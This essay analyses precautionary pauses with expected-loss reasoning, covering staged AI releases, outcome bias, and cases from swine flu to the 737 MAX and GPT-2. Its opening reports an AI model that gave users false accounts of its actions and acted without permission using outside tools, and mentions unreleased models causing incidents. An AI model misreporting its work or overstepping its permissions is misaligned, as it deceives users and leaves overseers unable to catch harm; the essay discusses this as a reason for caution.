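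The company then decided in September to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor in two ways. It sometimes gave users a false account of what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had also paused training its most advanced models the week before.

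The false reports make a staged release unsafe because they hide the harm that should stop the next step. Staging might otherwise suit unauthorised actions, since most would do limited damage and their number would grow with use. If only one harmful event in ten comes to light, $N$ apparently harmless uses rule out only chances of harm above $30/N$. With $B$ at 300 and $l$ at 100, the release can grow by just 10% a stage, and reaching a million uses takes 73 stages instead of ten. Holding the model back was therefore reasonable. Baronchelli agreed with the decision, but noted that the published information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm, so outsiders can't compare the expected losses. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher also quoted by the Science Media Centre, wants independent oversight of such decisions. He adds that training a model to do better on the tests where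 a problem appeared doesn't necessarily remove the cause. A developer who retrains a model should therefore restart its count of harmless uses from zero.

Some employees doubt that their companies should release their strongest models at all. More than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describe debates about whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to train new ones. Researchers disagree about whether the problems can be fixed. The report is good evidence that the debate exists, but anonymous sources can't show how many of their colleagues agree with them.

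Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from malicious users, but not from the model itself. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the worst recent incidents, including an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Internal use is better seen as the first stage of a release, and the company should count uses and harms there as it does in later stages. The pause in the developer's table removes all the danger, so a model that employees still use does not count as paused.

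### If the evaluation isn't finished in time

A release gate is a rule that a developer must meet a stated condition before starting the next stage. Tests often take longer than planned, so the rule also has to cover what happens if they are unfinished when the release is due.

Suppose the developer is still waiting for the perfect test described earlier. The chance of a defect is 1 in 2,000, so the expected loss is 5 from release and 3.5 from staging. Each extra delay adds a loss of 2 and has a chance $c$ of producing the test result. On average, the developer needs $1/c$ delays, for a total loss of about $2/c$. Waiting is therefore better than release if $c$ is above 40%, and better than staging if $c$ is above 57%.

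An overrun may be a warning, because testers take longer when they find something odd. If tests overran for 80% of defective systems and 20% of safe ones, an overrun would raise the chance of a defect from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 500. The expected loss would then be 20 for release and 5 for staging. Waiting would be better than release if $c$ were above 10%, and better than staging if $c$ were above 40%.

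The rules and proposals discussed so far handle missing evidence very differently. In August, OpenAI treated an unresolved test almost as if the model had failed it, and tightened security while testing continued. Anthropic relied more on its safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the protections in its 186-page report. That approach is sound if the protections work even against dangers the tests have missed, but METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring suggest they might not.

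Releasing on a fixed date is the weakest arrangement. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a sandbox that bars the most dangerous sectors from adopting the technology until a set date. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would also end on a set date, unless the law required the tests to be complete. A date makes sense in Acemoglu and Lensman's model because the passage of time is itself the test. But when a developer needs a particular test result, a fixed date lets the release go ahead without it and gives the company a reason to test slowly.

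The algorithm that Li and colleagues designed instead holds by default, admitting nobody new unless the data already show that the chance of overspending is small enough. An adaptive speed limit also lets the technology grow only as far as the regulator's information supports. The drawback of holding by default is that a test might never settle the question. For a useful system with a low chance of a defect, the developer could limit the total delay and, once that limit is reached, move to a small stage rather than a full release. If the feared harm is a single irrecoverable event, a small stage gives little protection, and the developer should keep holding until other evidence lowers the estimated risk.

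Whichever default a company prefers, it should choose it before it knows which model will be late. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Updating an old rule is sensible, but a company that can change the rule while a finished model is waiting for approval will be under pressure to change it so that the model passes.

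## Judging a precaution when nothing went wrong

Suppose a developer can only release or pause, and over several years it pauses twenty systems, each with a 1 in 500 chance of a severe defect. The pauses cost 200 in total and avert an expected loss of 400. Engineers later inspect every system. The chance that all twenty turn out to have been sound is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{500}\right)^{20}\approx 96\%$$

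The policy halves the developer's expected losses, but all twenty pauses will almost certainly look like mistakes. The developer would need about 350 such pauses for an even chance of stopping at least one disaster.

A critic might suspect that the true chance was only 1 in 10,000, in which case the pauses averted an expected loss of 20 and wasted 180. Twenty sound systems are only weak evidence for the critic's figure, because that result would occur 99.8% of the time if the critic were right and 96% of the time if the developer were right. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should end up only 51% sure of the critic's.

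Even that small shift depends on the inspections. If nobody looks for the defect, a pause that prevented a disaster leaves the same record as one that was never needed, so the absence of a disaster afterward is no evidence of whether the pause was needed.

A developer who recklessly released all twenty systems would save 200 and have a 96% chance of suffering no harm. A company that promoted managers based on their results would therefore usually promote reckless managers over careful ones.

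### Outcome bias

People judge decisions by their results, even when they know everything the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation for a 55-year-old man. It would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students' average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched cases, they rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and lower 9% of the time.

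The experimenters asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 people, also found the effect.

Another experiment is closer to the case of a needless pause. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, and he took the $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 15.1 if they read that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if they read that it would have won. Across all the gambles, the result a person passed up affected the ratings about half as much as the result the person got. People therefore give a cautious decision maker less credit when the danger turns out not to have been real, which is nearly always the case for a rare harm.

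Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are sometimes fair evidence. If outsiders don't know what the decision maker knew, a bad result is a reason to suspect a bad decision. Outcomes can also improve the estimates for later decisions of the same kind. Neither point helps much in judging twenty pauses in which nothing went wrong, because that was the likely result under almost any estimate of the risk.

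### What to ask instead

A fair review has to use what people knew and assumed when they decided. It can ask:

- What probability of harm did they state beforehand, and on what evidence?
- What losses did they assume, including the losses from the precaution?
- Which cheaper options did they consider?
- What did they learn while the precaution lasted?
- Did they end it when the reason for it ended?

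Nobody can answer these questions later unless someone wrote the answers down. The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg reached that conclusion from their study of the 1976 swine flu programme. In *Reflections* (1978), they recommend that officials state their assumptions publicly and attach probabilities to them if they can. If they can't, officials should say what evidence would make them change course, and to what, as one adviser had asked in 1976. Neustadt and Fineberg accept that doctors dislike giving numbers they can't call scientific. But two experts can agree that a danger is "possible" while having entirely different dangers in mind, and if they give different numbers, they have to explain why.

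A stated probability of 1 in 500 is hard to check even over a whole career. Decision makers are easier to judge if they also forecast more common events. If the developer says each pause has a 20% chance of uncovering a serious fault, and is right, there is only about a 1% chance that twenty pauses will uncover none. Finding none would be good evidence that its engineers worry too much.

### Swine flu, 1976

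In February 1976 a new influenza virus infected up to 500 recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. Thirteen fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and few people under 50 had any immunity to it. By March nobody had found it spreading anywhere else, but President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

Members of the government's advisory committee later recalled that their private estimates of the chance of a pandemic mostly ranged from 2% to 20%. They didn't discuss these numbers at their meeting, and Ford heard only that a pandemic was possible. One member, Reuel Stallones, explained the logic as a table with four cells: a pandemic or none, with or without a vaccination programme. Public health suffered avoidable harm only in the cell with a pandemic and no programme. Vaccination dominates in such a table, so the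 probability of a pandemic doesn't matter, but the table omits harm from the vaccine.

Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) polled experts and used a probability of 10%. They estimated that an epidemic could cost over $6 billion if nobody acted. The programme's budget was $137 million. If vaccination would have prevented half the damage, it was worthwhile at any probability above about 4.6%, so the rule supported it at 10% and opposed it at 2%. (By their own more detailed estimates, Schoenbaum and colleagues found that offering the vaccine to everyone did not bring the largest net benefit. They could justify a programme for adults of 25 and over if more than 59% accepted.)

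Making the vaccine and giving it to people were separate decisions. Manufacturers had to start at once to have vaccine by the autumn, but officials did not have to decide in March whether to inject it. Fineberg later told WNYC Studios that making the vaccine was a kind of insurance, and that officials never separated that decision from the choice to immunise everyone. One adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would lead them to stockpile the vaccine instead. The World Health Organization chose to "wait and see", although Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, attributes this to the limits on what its member states could do about vaccine.

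By October there had been six more months without an outbreak. Suppose that half of the $137 million paid for giving the injections. Once the vaccine had been made, injecting it was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was still above 2.3%. If a pandemic strain had an 80% chance of causing an outbreak in those six months, the absence of one lowered the probability of a pandemic from 10% to 2.2%. If it had only a 50% chance, the probability was still 5.3%. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, note that the 1918 virus appeared in April but did not cause widespread outbreaks until late summer, which is a reason to prefer the 50% assumption.

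At the experts' estimate of 10%, the expected-loss rule therefore supported making the vaccine. Whether to inject it was a close call that depended on a judgment nobody recorded. The side effects made the call closer, because the vaccine appeared to cause about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, per 100,000 people, or about 450 among the 45 million vaccinated. Officials stopped the vaccinations on 16 December, with no sign of the virus.

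Sencer and Millar, who helped to run the programme, argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. That is a fair reply to anyone who calls the programme foolish because no pandemic came, but it doesn't explain why the officials had no plan for the most likely outcome, which was no pandemic.

### Two vaccine pauses, 2021

By 16 March 2021, 17 EU countries had suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of blood clots, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. Europe's medicines regulator had found no more clots overall than usual. But Germany had found seven cases of a rare clot in the brain among 1.6 million people vaccinated, more than chance would explain.

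In *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2…*, Faranda, Alberti and colleagues (2021) used an epidemic model to estimate the deaths a suspension would cause. They assumed 6 suspicious clots per million doses and 100,000 doses a day. The last column below applies those two figures to each pause and treats every clot as fatal.

| Length of pause | Extra COVID-19 deaths, Italy | Extra COVID-19 deaths, France | Clot deaths avoided during the pause, at most |
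|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 260 | 130 | 2 |
| 7 days | 790 | 160 | 4 |
| 14 days | 1,700 | 430 | 8 |

The model is crude. It assumes that no other vaccine filled the gap, so its death counts are probably too high. The true clot rate might also have been higher than early reports suggested. But for a week's pause in Italy, these two errors would have to combine to a factor of nearly 200 to change the answer.

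A pause can still be worthwhile if it produces information that improves later decisions. Here the information mattered a great deal because the balance of risk and benefit depended on age. *Vaccine suspension, risk, and precaution in a pandemic* (Pugh, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2022) quotes estimates for times when little virus was circulating. Per 100,000 people in their twenties, the vaccine would cause 1.1 clots and prevent 0.8 admissions to intensive care. Among the same number of people in their sixties, it would cause 0.2 clots and prevent 14.1 admissions. Restricting the vaccine to older people was therefore sensible in countries with little virus or plenty of other vaccines.

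Regulators didn't need a general suspension to learn this. Britain kept vaccinating, and on 7 April it recommended an alternative for people under 30. Under the expected-loss rule, Britain's approach was justified and the blanket suspensions were not, at least where infections were common and no other vaccine was ready to replace the missing doses.

The American pause of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine is easier to defend. The CDC, the US public health agency, and the drug regulator recommended it on 13 April after six cases of a rare clot. On 23 April, after 15 cases in about 8 million doses, the CDC's advisers backed resuming use with a warning. According to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, the model used to guide the advisers projected that resuming at half the old rate would prevent 586 to 1,435 deaths over six months and cause 26 cases of clotting. If those effects were spread evenly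 over the six months, ten days without the vaccine would mean about 30 to 80 more deaths and one or two fewer clots.

That estimate overstates the harm of the pause, because most Americans could get a different vaccine within days. The delay also gave officials time to warn doctors that a standard treatment for clots could make this kind worse. For women under 50, the balance was close, since every million doses of the paused vaccine prevented about six deaths and caused about seven clotting cases. Because other vaccines were available, the rule gave at least some support for a short pause, and the pause ended as soon as the advisers had reviewed the cases.

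### The Boeing 737 MAX

Investigators confirmed the danger that led regulators to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these new airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. The type had made roughly half a million flights. If it had been as safe as an ordinary jet, with about one fatal crash in five million flights, the chance of two or more crashes in that many flights would have been about 1 in 200. Regulators around the world grounded it within days of the second crash. Investigators traced both crashes to flight-control software that relied on a single sensor.

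The case for grounding the Boeing 737 MAX was weaker after the first crash. In December 2018 the US aviation regulator estimated that, without a repair, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of some 45 years. At that rate of one crash every three years, waiting six months for a repair carried a 1 in 6 chance of another crash and about 30 expected deaths. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure US agencies use, the expected loss was $300 million, probably less than the cost of grounding the fleet for that long. The regulator's mistake was more in its estimate of the risk than in its decision to keep the planes flying.

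After the second crash, the estimated rate was one crash every five months. At that rate, about 35 people would die each month, a loss of $350 million a month. The grounding lasted twenty months in the United States and cost Boeing about $20 billion, or $1 billion a month. Counting only deaths, the expected-loss rule may not support the full twenty months, though planned deliveries would have more than doubled the fleet and therefore the danger. The rule did support grounding the planes in March 2019, when a few weeks of investigation could show whether the crashes had a common cause and few people expected the repair to take so long.

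### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan gradually shut down its other reactors, which had helped to supply about 30% of its electricity. Only two of them ran between May 2012 and August 2015, for about a year. No second accident occurred, and hardly anyone would have expected one in so short a time.

Power companies burned imported fuel instead, and electricity prices rose. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the higher prices led people in Japan's 21 largest cities to use less heating, which caused at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014. Those cities hold 28% of Japan's population, so the national total would be about 4,600 if the effect was the same elsewhere.

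The world had seen three major accidents in roughly 14,500 years of reactor operation. At that rate, 50 Japanese reactors running for four years would have had about a 4% chance of another. Radiation from the Fukushima accident killed very few people, but officials linked more than 2,000 deaths to the evacuation and its aftermath. If another accident would have killed 2,500 people, the shutdown averted about 100 expected deaths. Even if Japan's reactors were ten times as dangerous as the world average, it averted about 1,000.

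The estimate of deaths from higher prices is less certain than a count of crash victims, but it would have to be several times too high to reverse the comparison. It also leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution. The expected-loss rule supported stopping reactors for inspection, because Fukushima had shown that engineers had underestimated the tsunami risk. It did not support keeping nearly all of them closed for years, including those that faced much less danger from the sea.

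### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". It had also learned that readers found the larger models' text somewhat more credible, that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and that a detector could recognise the model's output about 95% of the time.

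Headlines had called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", and the phrase became a joke. GPT-2's harmlessness is good evidence that models of about that strength do little harm, but it is nearly irrelevant to a model that can break into computers. Critics of AI safety therefore make a weak inference when a company holds a model back and they still argue that the warnings about GPT-2 were wrong, so the new ones probably are too.

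By the questions above, OpenAI's record is mixed. It gave no probability, so nobody can say whether its estimate was too high. The delay did little harm, because the full model had few commercial uses and researchers could work with the smaller ones. Once the full model was public, nobody could have withdrawn it. OpenAI ended the precaution when the evidence came in, and by then outsiders had built a comparable model, so holding GPT-2 back longer would have prevented less. If the nine-month delay cost the public $1 million and would have prevented half of a $1 billion loss from misuse, the expected-loss rule justified it at any probability of that misuse above 1 in 500. Both amounts are guesses, but the delay was at least a reasonable bet.

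Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, which drew the same suspicion of exaggeration, but this time outsiders could test the claim. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In June 2026 Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find and combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, which put the model around seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was indeed about as good, and some of their tests were too easy to separate the stronger models.

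The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws rose to 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for that money. In curl, a heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin put himself at "50/50" in response to a charge that he had been too alarmist.

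Sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 went on general release without a catastrophe. But GPT-5.5 was the weaker model, and even a release with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe would cause none nine times in ten.

The review supports the main reason for holding Mythos Preview back, since Epoch AI concluded that wide access would probably force defenders to repair flaws much faster. It also suggests that part of the benefit came from paying for the search, which Anthropic could have done with a shorter delay. Without an estimate of the damage an earlier release would have caused, nobody can calculate whether the rule justified the full two-month delay.

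### What false alarms do to trust

The strongest practical objection to false alarms is that people stop heeding warnings. In the example of twenty pauses, each pause causes a loss of 10 and averts an expected loss of 20. If each false alarm also loses trust worth more than about 10, the policy does more harm than good.

The vaccine pauses provide some of the best evidence on how large that loss is. Many experts expected the AstraZeneca suspensions to discourage vaccination, and a poll taken at the time found that more people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy thought the vaccine unsafe than safe. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared 19 countries that paused with 9 that did not. After the pause, uptake of a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine was 0.5% lower in the countries that paused, and uptake of both doses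 was 1.5% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. News of the suspensions also reached the countries that did not pause, so the comparison could miss a drop in uptake that occurred in both groups.

*Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) surveyed Americans before, during and after the Johnson & Johnson pause. Among the unvaccinated, the share who were hesitant rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. Some of the rise probably occurred because willing people got vaccinated and left the group. Neither study found a large loss of trust from one short pause that officials explained openly.

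Repeated false alarms may do more damage. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared parts of the United States where different shares of tornado warnings were false. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people than otherwise expected.

Whether such an effect outweighs the benefit of a precaution depends on which later warnings people ignore. Suppose each false alarm makes people one percentage point less likely to heed each of the next twenty warnings. If those are ordinary warnings, each with a 1 in 500 chance of a severe defect, heeding each one brings a net gain of 10, so the false alarm reduces the total expected gain by only 2. Compliance would have to fall by five points for the loss to reach 10. But if just one of the later warnings concerns a system with a 1 in 10 chance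 of a severe defect, heeding it is worth 990, and a one-point drop in compliance with that warning alone reduces the expected gain by 9.9.

A developer can limit this loss by publishing the odds with the warning. People who hear in advance that 499 out of 500 such pauses will prove unnecessary have less reason to feel misled when one does. Officials in 1976 gave the public no odds. Manufacturers then refused to release the vaccine until the government protected them from lawsuits, and Sencer and Millar think the public took this to mean that something was wrong with the vaccine.
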